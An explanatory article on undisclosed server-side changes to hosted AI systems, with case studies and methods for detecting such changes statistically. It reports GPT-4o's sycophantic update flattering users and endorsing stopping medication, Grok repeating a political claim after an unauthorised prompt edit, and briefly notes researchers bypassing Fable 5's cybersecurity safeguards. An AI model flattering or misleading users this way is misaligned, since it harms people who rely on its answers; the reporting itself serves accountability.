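# Silent server-side changes to AI products and public accountability

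## What a silent change to a hosted AI system is

A hosted AI system is an AI model and its surrounding software that a company runs on its own servers and people use over the internet. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The company that runs the system is its provider, whether or not it trained the model. Most people use such a system through a chat window or an app. Programs use an interface called an API, and each API request includes a model ID, a short name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 that the customer uses to choose a model.

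A hosted AI system runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can change it at any time without users installing anything. The product name and model ID often stay the same. Answers to the same question also vary by chance, so a user who gets a refusal today but got an answer last week may be unable to tell whether the system has changed.

### One request, step by step

When someone types a question about a blood test into a chat app, the message passes through several components before an answer comes back. The order of the components varies by product.

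A request often goes first to a router, which selects the model or server that will handle it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router in ChatGPT, which picks either a fast model or a slower "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering. The choice depends on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" models take over. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as users switching models by hand, so its choices can shift without anyone deciding on a particular change. OpenAI also changes the routing deliberately. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 it began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to the fast model, GPT-5 Instant, instead of to reasoning models.

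The provider then places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. The prompt is ordinary text, and OpenAI says it is easy to modify but affects answers less than further training does. In January 2026, OpenAI used a new system prompt to give GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. Anthropic publishes the core system prompt for its Claude apps and updates it from time to time. Anthropic's *System prompts* says these updates do not apply to the API, so the same model can behave differently in the apps and through the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the prompt that it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

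A safety classifier, a separate and smaller model, may inspect the question before the main model answers it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the biology classifier so broadly that almost every biology question went to a less capable model, with a notice to the user. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these diversions fell by about 85% in the company's own tests, and lists the interpretation of lab results among the uses that should benefit. The same question about a blood test could therefore go to the weaker model in July and to Fable 5 in late August, although Anthropic had changed only the classifier.

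A provider can also change the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, which determine how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. New weights are probably what most people imagine when they hear that a model has changed, but the product name can stay the same. OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, included further training of GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress, and OpenAI kept the name. Providers don't always say what they changed. In May 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to write fewer overlong and bullet-heavy answers, without specifying whether it had changed the weights, the prompt or both.

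The weights produce probabilities, and a sampling step then picks one token at a time, partly at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) shows how this step can change while the weights stay the same. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are reasonable, and a random number decides between them. With a watermark, the randomness comes from a secret key combined with the preceding few words. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can later estimate how likely it is that Claude wrote the text. Anthropic began with new models and has since added the watermark to much older ones, including Claude Opus 3, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Providers also set how long a reasoning model works before it answers. OpenAI shortened that time for some settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026.

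Finally, an output filter may check the finished text and withhold it. Every step depends on the code that runs the model on its hardware, and providers rewrite that code too. OpenAI's *Changelog* for the API reports that in February 2026 GPT-5.2 became about 40% faster with its weights unchanged. In March OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told customers that some image tasks might improve. OpenAI did not issue a new model ID for either change.

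Everything on this path apart from the weights makes up the serving layer.

### Snapshots, aliases and a promise about weights

A snapshot is one fixed set of weights released under its own model ID. An alias is a name that the provider can repoint from one snapshot to another. OpenAI's alias gpt-5.6 points to gpt-5.6-sol. Its alias chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI recommends a different model for production work. Google offers Gemini aliases that always point to the latest stable version. In 2025 Anthropic advised developers to use its "-latest" aliases only for experiments and to put dated IDs in finished applications.

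A model name's form does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its IDs with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic says this confusion is common. Even *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study that scores providers on what they disclose about changes, lists claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage and treats that generation's IDs as fixed in another.

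AI companies have long promised stable models more for their APIs than for their chat apps. In 2023, when users suspected that OpenAI's models were getting worse, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that the models in the API were static and did not change without notice. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) pointed out that this reply did not mention ChatGPT.

Anthropic now promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the model behind an ID will stay the same for the lifetime of that ID, with no updates to the model's "weights or configuration". A new version gets a new ID. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 as claude-fable-5-2.

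The same document also sets out the limits of the promise. Routers, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the ID and the weights stay the same, and Anthropic acknowledges that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. It tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of an unexpected difference under a previously stable ID. Naming a snapshot in every request therefore removes one important source of change by fixing the weights, but changes to the serving layer can still affect the answers. Whether a difference is minor also depends on the user. Few people writing code would have noticed the new biology classifier, but it may have determined which model replied to someone with questions about lab results.

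### What counts as a silent update

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update in two ways. In their main text, an update to a system already in use is silent if it "materially affects user-facing behavior" and the provider has not told the public about it. For scoring, they treat a change as silent if no disclosure links it to a specific named version and an effective date. The first definition excludes trivial repairs. The second is stricter about disclosure, so a blog post about general improvements would not count. Under the two definitions combined, a silent update is a change that materially affects what users get and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date.

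The weak point in Abraham and Bucknall's definition is the word "materially". They criticize existing rules for using words like "material" and "substantial" without a clear threshold, but their own definition has the same problem. Anthropic reports that its watermark has no practical effect on the content or quality of Claude's text. If that is right, adding it to an old model would not have been a silent update, even without an announcement. Changing a classifier without telling anyone clearly can be one, even if the weights stay the same, as Abraham and Bucknall say.

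They sort changes into three classes:

- **Model-layer changes** alter the weights. Besides further training, the class includes distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run).
- **System-layer changes** affect the prompt, classifiers, routing, the tools and documents a model can use, its computing budget, or the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens.
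- **Surface-layer changes** concern where and how people meet the model. Examples are differences between a chatbot and the API, or the substitution of one model for another in the middle of a session.

Repointing an alias fits best in the first class, since users get different weights under the same name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the ID deepseek-chat in service through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek published notes on these releases, so the changes were not secret, but a program that used the ID throughout still received responses from a succession of models.

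The classes overlap in some cases. When Anthropic updates the prompt in its apps but not in the API, it makes a system-layer change that also widens the surface-layer difference between the two. Sellers of the same model can also differ. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI models by default, which OpenAI's own API does not have. Test results from one service may therefore be a poor guide to the other.

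### Two senses of "silent"

A provider can make a change without telling the public, by leaving it out of its documents, or without telling the affected user, by giving no sign that it has altered a particular answer. A practice may be silent in one of these senses but not the other.

Anthropic disclosed an example in the system card for Fable 5, the safety document it published with the model in June 2026. It wrote that it would make Claude less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, and that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the passage. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by modifying the prompt, by using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal signals as it runs) or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training only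 a small number of the model's weights). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The practice was publicly documented in the 319-page card, but users were not told when it had weakened an answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic stopped hiding the safeguards a day after release.

If Anthropic had moved the boundary of its biology classifier without announcing it, users would still have seen a notice each time another model took over, but outsiders would have had no record of when the rule changed. ChatGPT's router is an intermediate case. OpenAI states that ChatGPT tells users which model is active when they ask, which helps only those who think to do so.

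A dated public entry lets an evaluator compare results from before and after a change, but a user cannot tell from it which answers were affected. An on-screen notice helps the user but not the evaluator.

### Why live systems change, and who needs them not to

Many of the reasons for silent changes are good. They can repair faults, as OpenAI's image fix did for every GPT-5.4 customer without any of them having to act. Stopping abuse can be more urgent. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If such a repair came only with a new model ID, customers who stayed on the old one would remain exposed, and so would anyone they could harm. However, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

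Cost and speed can also motivate changes. ChatGPT's router distributes work among several models, some of which Fortune (2025) described as weaker and cheaper and others as stronger and more expensive. OpenAI reduced thinking time because, it said, users preferred faster responses. The law can also force a change. Anthropic, for example, introduced its watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act.

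But some people's work depends on the system staying the same. Developers write prompts and software to suit how a model behaves, and OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* acknowledges that even subtle differences in its responses may affect workflows. Researchers need others to be able to repeat their experiments. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a group asked for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's fast model so that the model behind their published results would keep behaving the same way. They did not mind OpenAI keeping the built-in system prompt secret, as long as it stayed fixed.

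Customers in regulated industries have to explain past decisions. FINOS's *Lack of foundation model versioning*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks for finance, warns that a firm may be unable to reproduce an earlier output, find the cause of an error or explain a model change to an auditor. It adds that a firm may have no chance to test the new model before its business depends on it.

Regulators also rely on systems staying the same, though less directly, when they use the safety evaluations that providers publish. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer, while many changes after release happen in the system layer. The safety results an official reads may therefore cover the current weights but an earlier system prompt and earlier classifiers.

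## Working out what happened in past cases

Someone who suspects a silent update usually has only a few odd answers and other people's complaints to go on. It helps to ask the same questions every time:

1. Which layer changed: the weights, the serving layer, or only the way one product uses the model?
2. When did the change start and end?
3. Which users, models and services did it reach?
4. Who noticed it first?
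5. How long did the provider take to confirm it?
6. What public record remains?

The answer to the fifth question depends on whether response time is measured from the change or from the first complaint. A provider may reply within a day of the first complaint and still be a month late, if the change had already been live for a month. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because each became known only because somebody noticed the change or the provider admitted it.

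### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI rolled out new weights for GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

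OpenAI traced the problem to training. It refines its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law cites a post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

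Before launch, expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching it because the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so a model that pleased people too much would do well on both.

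By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, the quickest fix available, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Answers from Friday, early Monday and Wednesday could therefore have come from three different systems, all called GPT-4o.

On 25 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the GPT-4o update had "improved both intelligence and personality", as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025). That day's release notes mention "subtle changes" to make the model more proactive in conversation. The public had a date and a model name but no useful description of what had changed. OpenAI conceded that its notes had contained too little information and that, expecting the effect to be subtle, it had not announced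 the update proactively.

OpenAI's rollback changed only future answers. Georgetown Law asked how the company had informed people who had already received harmful answers, but left the question open. It added that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

### How far OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain each update's known limitations. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, welcomed this as finally bringing proper release notes. In August 2024, by contrast, OpenAI had introduced a GPT-4o update with the words "Bug fixes and performance improvements", and explained that it did not yet know how to measure and describe such changes in detail.

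The release notes have improved since then. On 12 May 2025 OpenAI recorded a change to GPT-4o's system instructions that only helped ChatGPT call its image tool when asked for a picture. In the first half of 2026 it published dated notes on a new personality prompt and on several updates to its fast models. On 6 August 2026 it posted a dated notice for API customers when it moved the alias chat-latest to a newer snapshot. In October OpenAI warned in its *ChatGPT release notes* that some subscribers might see GPT-6.1 Terra in place of GPT-6.1 Sol in one of the default settings.

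There have been lapses too. OpenAI deployed a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, to improve the length of answers, and its own automated monitoring then detected more flagged content. The notes first mention the snapshot on 6 June 2025, less than a week after its deployment, when OpenAI was already withdrawing it. Users learned of the update only from the notice of its removal.

A clearer breach began on 10 January 2026, when OpenAI cut the thinking time for the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, for Extended, the setting for people who want the model to reason for longer. OpenAI did not mention any of this in its release notes until 4 February, when it restored the Extended setting. For those 25 days, people who had asked for more reasoning got less than before. OpenAI didn't publish any measure of how much worse the answers were, so it is hard to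 say whether the change was material.

OpenAI has been worse at listing limitations. A June 2025 note on ChatGPT's voice mode warns of unexpected variations in pitch and occasional gibberish. The February to May 2026 notes on the fast models describe improvements and, in one case, the removal of a feature, but none lists a known limitation. Overall, OpenAI seems to have kept the first half of its promise fairly well and the second half poorly. This judgement covers only changes that OpenAI eventually disclosed, and any undisclosed ones would make its record worse.

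### Anthropic's three serving faults, August and September 2025

The weights had changed in the GPT-4o case, but in August 2025 many users of Anthropic's models got worse answers even though the weights stayed the same. Anthropic eventually found three unrelated faults in its serving layer, which it described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

The first was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4, at first about 0.8%, went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, caused many more requests to be misrouted. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once one message had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30%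 of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted.

The second fault began on 25 August, when a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused errors in the step that produces tokens. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

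The third is the hardest to explain, and it shows how a sensible repair can expose an older bug. The steps were roughly these:

- Claude computed the probability of each possible next token in 16-bit numbers, but parts of the TPU work natively in 32-bit numbers. The compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster.
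- Two operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether. In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem.
- In late August 2025 engineers rewrote the sampling code. They believed they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround.
- The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

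The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 traffic. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Users noticed before Anthropic did, and complaints spiked on 29 August. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on its public status site, gave dates and affected models for two of the faults. That was 11 days after the spike and 35 days after the first fault began. The full postmortem followed on 17 September. The two documents give slightly different dates. For example, the status page lists 5 September as the end of the Haiku fault, while the postmortem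 puts the rollback on 4 September. An evaluator who wants to discard contaminated results should leave a margin of a day or two on either side of the published dates.

Anthropic acknowledged several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback (Willison, *Anthropic*, 2025). The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic also had no good way to match online complaints to recent infrastructure changes, and nobody immediately connected the spike in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change.

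How much the faults affected people depended heavily on where they used Claude. On Amazon's cloud, the misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, while on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000. The other two faults did not affect either service, so a researcher testing Sonnet 4 through Google's cloud could have honestly reported that nothing was wrong.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot check that in general, but other engineers could examine the code Anthropic published to illustrate the compiler bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) includes a comment from one of them, Mike Hearn, who was unimpressed by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of code). Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations,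 run continuously on the systems that customers use.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months later Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, which reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Users began complaining in early March 2026 that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in how its products used the models. The API was unaffected, so a test that sent requests straight to the API could not have found the changes.

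On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking had made the program look frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much shorter waits for most tasks, and it explained the change in a dialog in the product. Most users stayed on the new default, but Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers to shorter waits.

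The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores recently processed text in a cache, which reduces the processing needed for the next request, and clears it after a period of inactivity. When someone returned after more than an hour, the system had to process the whole conversation again. To reduce that processing, Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the person returned. The code instead dropped it at every later turn in the session, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. The repeated deletions also made the cache ineffective, and Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

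On 16 April Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. Only one of these showed a drop, of 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. Confirming a drop that small requires many test items.

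Anthropic's tests missed only the bug and the prompt change. Anthropic knew about the effect of lower effort but misjudged how much users would mind. The bug occurred only in sessions that had sat idle for an hour, which ordinary tests rarely simulate, and both human and automated code review missed it. Many employees were also using different builds of Claude Code from the public one. An experiment running only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested public builds. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The tests missed the prompt change because the original set of evaluations was too narrow.

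Anthropic's first public response made matters worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives attributed the complaints to changes in response time and token use, and pointed out that both were in the public changelog. Some users felt that the company had blamed them. The changelog defence was weak, because a list of intended changes could not have warned anyone about a bug the company had not yet found. Anthropic explained the caching bug 28 days after releasing it and almost two weeks after fixing it.

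Outsiders had also gathered evidence, of uneven quality. The most substantial was Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, her findings closely fitted the three causes, though the postmortem did not confirm every finding. Nolan also reported that the security firm TrustedSec had measured a 47% fall in code quality, and that another firm, Veracode, had found vulnerabilities in 52% of Opus 4.7's coding tasks. The Veracode figure is poor evidence of a decline because it compares different models, and the older Claude models it tested had vulnerabilities in 50% and 51% of tasks.

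Some questions remained open. One Reddit user claimed that the instruction to be brief was still in the prompt after Anthropic had said it was gone. Others complained that Claude Code handed work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that these handoffs were visible only in detailed logs. The postmortem did not address that complaint. InfoQ quoted a commenter who objected to Anthropic changing the prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one, and asked the company to at least tell users about such changes.

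Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, to release risky changes gradually and to have more staff use the public build. It also set up an account on X to explain product decisions. Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. That can be true of the weights, but it intentionally changed the default effort in March, and its own tests had shown a small loss of intelligence.

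### Grok's system prompt, 2025

Anthropic took more than a week to find the caching bug, but when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed in May 2025, users could see the change at once. For a few hours on 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in its replies on X, whatever people asked, including in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics. Two days later, 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) added xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic.

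xAI did not name the person. It did admit that whoever edited the prompt had got around its review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to stop employees changing the prompt without a review, to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some of its sources.

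xAI did publish the prompts. Anyone could now read Grok's standing instructions and compare one version with the next, which nobody could do in February. But a published prompt has limits as a record. Readers have to take xAI's word that the text on GitHub is the text Grok actually receives, and a prompt cannot account for every strange answer. Soon after the May incident Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the modified prompt was responsible.

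Publication did not prevent a third incident, in July 2025. xAI again had to reverse changes to Grok's prompt, this time after racist responses.

### A redirected Gemini model and rerouted ChatGPT conversations

A provider can also leave a model unchanged but redirect its users to a different one. On 6 May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The previous preview's ID ended in its date, 03-25. Google redirected that ID to the new version, 05-06, and told developers that they did not need to do anything. The announcement, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), mentions the redirection near the end, after several paragraphs about better coding. In 2023, before he moved to Google, Logan Kilpatrick had assured OpenAI's customers that API models did not change without notice.

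This was not strictly a silent update, because the notice gave a date and both versions, but many developers missed it. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a long thread on Google's developer forum, one developer said he had requested the March model, seen the May version named in the API's response, and spent hours looking for an error in his own code. Others there reported worse results on long documents and legal texts, though mostly from their own use. The strongest objection was that a date in a model ID suggests the model is fixed, and the developers wanted Google to say whether it guaranteed that. According to the thread's title, Google formally responded after eight days.

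Forum members compared outputs and found that the redirection was incomplete, because Google's cloud service, Vertex AI, still served the original March model under the same ID. Google later redirected the May preview's ID too. In another forum thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a reply confirmed that the ID now led to the general release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI's rerouting in ChatGPT was harder to see, because it happened inside a conversation and could affect a single message. On 2 September 2025, the company said it planned to send conversations that showed signs of "acute distress" to reasoning models. By late September, ChatGPT was sending some messages to another model on much broader grounds. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, self-published by lex-au, dates the discovery to 27 September, when users found an undocumented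 model called gpt-5-chat-safety in technical data from their chats.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day and confirmed that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that this went well beyond the acute distress in the earlier post. Some paying subscribers were angry at choosing one model and receiving another. They could not turn the routing off, and it was not clear when a switch had happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, whereas the hidden limits Anthropic later put on Claude Fable 5 gave users no such sign. The routing first appeared in the release notes on 3 October. OpenAI confirmed the system soon after users found it but did not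 say when the test had begun, so outsiders cannot work out which earlier conversations it affected.

### Health summaries in Google Search, January 2026

In January 2026, a Guardian investigation prompted Google to remove AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, for some searches. The investigation had found false and misleading health information in the summaries, including bogus information about liver function tests that experts called "dangerous" (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) names two of the affected searches, both asking for the normal range of liver tests. Two days after the Guardian's report, Gizmodo confirmed that neither search still produced a summary.

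Google said it does not comment on individual removals, but it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies. Slightly rewording the same questions could still bring up a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

Most of the six questions have no public answer in this case. Nobody outside Google knows when the wrong information first appeared, how many people read it or how many searches Google has since blocked. Google published no entry that someone who had relied on a summary could find. The case fits Menczer's (2026) complaint in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when such guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. Without the newspaper's searches before and after, there would be little evidence that Google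 had changed anything.

### The cases side by side

The table counts the time to confirmation from the start of a change where the date is known.

| Case | What changed | Start and end | Who was affected | Who noticed first | Time to confirmation | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Weights, and perhaps the system prompt | 24–29 April 2025 | ChatGPT users | OpenAI's testers had doubts before launch | 5 days | Brief release note, then a detailed postmortem |
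| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | Target of a dated model ID | From 6 May 2025 | Users of the Gemini API, but not of Vertex AI | Google announced it | Same day | Announcement naming both versions |
| Grok | System prompt | 14 May 2025, for a few hours | People asking Grok questions on X | Users | 2 days | Statement on X; prompts on GitHub |
| Claude serving faults | Routing, server configuration and sampling code | 5 August to mid-September 2025 | Up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour; some requests to other models | Users | 35 days from the first fault | Dated status notices and a postmortem |
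| ChatGPT safety routing | Router | Start unknown; found 27 September 2025 | Users in sensitive or emotional conversations | Users | 1 day after discovery | Executive's post, then a release note |
| Google health summaries | Which searches produce a summary | Removed by 11 January 2026 | People searching for liver test ranges | The Guardian | Google does not comment on individual removals | Press reports only |
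| GPT-5.2 Extended thinking | Thinking time | 10 January to 4 February 2026 | ChatGPT users who chose Extended | Not disclosed | 25 days | Release note, after the fact |
| Claude Code: default effort | Product setting | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users who kept the default | Anthropic announced it | Same day | Dialog in the product and a postmortem |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Product code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions left idle for over an hour | Users | 28 days | Postmortem |
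| Claude Code: length limit | System prompt | 16–20 April 2026 | Claude Code users | Anthropic measured it after users complained | 7 days | Postmortem |

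## Detecting a change from outside

A statistical test can provide firmer evidence of a change than users' complaints and a few odd answers. The tester collects answers to the same prompts at two times, then works out how often two sets of answers would differ this much if the system had not changed.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the problem a general form. For each prompt, a model has a probability distribution over possible answers, and the tester must decide from samples whether the system under test has the same distribution as a trusted reference. To check for a change over time, the tester uses earlier answers from the same API as the reference. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, the tester can instead run a copy and check whether a company selling access to the model serves the published version.

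The quality of such a test depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of unchanged systems it flags, and its power, the share of changed systems it catches. A stricter threshold lowers both. Continuous monitoring needs a very low false-alarm rate, because a test with a 5% rate, run hourly for a year, would produce about 440 false alarms on an unchanged system.

Benchmarks can also reveal a change, as they did in Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study of ChatGPT, but two systems can get the same score with quite different answers. Short-answer benchmarks leave out most of what people use models for, such as writing code or long texts.

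### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the system converts the logits into probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how far the highest scores dominate:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. As the temperature falls towards 0, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit. At exactly 0 the system should always choose that token.

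Answers can vary even at temperature 0 because the logits fluctuate. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, slightly affects rounding in the calculations. Successive requests may also run on different chips. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks and found that each token's log probability (logprob) fluctuated around a steady average. A tester who treated any difference as a change would therefore raise a false alarm almost at once.

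Metadata from the provider is not enough to detect a change. OpenAI's older API returns a field called system_fingerprint, now marked as deprecated, which is supposed to identify the configuration that handled a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these values over two months, using the same prompt at temperature 0 for six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, and no single fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Even dated snapshots rotated through dozens of values. Ristea and Mavroudis did not compare the answers, so their figures do not show how much the models' behaviour varied.

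### Comparing whole answers: Model Equality Testing

The test that Gao and colleagues recommend needs only text. In their main experiments it worked like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the system under test, at temperature 1 and up to 50 tokens long.
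3. Take two answers to the same prompt, line them up and count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Average this count over pairs within the reference set, over pairs within the test set, and over mixed pairs with one answer from each.
5. Add the two within-set averages and subtract twice the mixed average. The result estimates the distance between the two systems.

Suppose that two answers within each set match at 12 of 50 positions on average. If the systems are identical, pairs with one answer from each set should also match at about 12 positions, and the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If those pairs match at only 9 positions, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

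To judge whether 6 is large, the tester needs to know what distances chance alone produces. The tester can estimate these by drawing both sets from the reference many times and calculating the distance each time. The p-value is the share of these trials that give a distance at least as large as the observed one. A small p-value is evidence of a real difference.

Statisticians call this kind of distance the maximum mean discrepancy, and it allows many ways of scoring how alike two answers are. Counting only exact duplicates would eventually reveal any difference, but a small sample of long answers may contain no duplicates. Counting the positions where two answers have the same token needs much less data. However, this method would miss the difference between two systems that use the same tokens equally often at each position but combine them differently.

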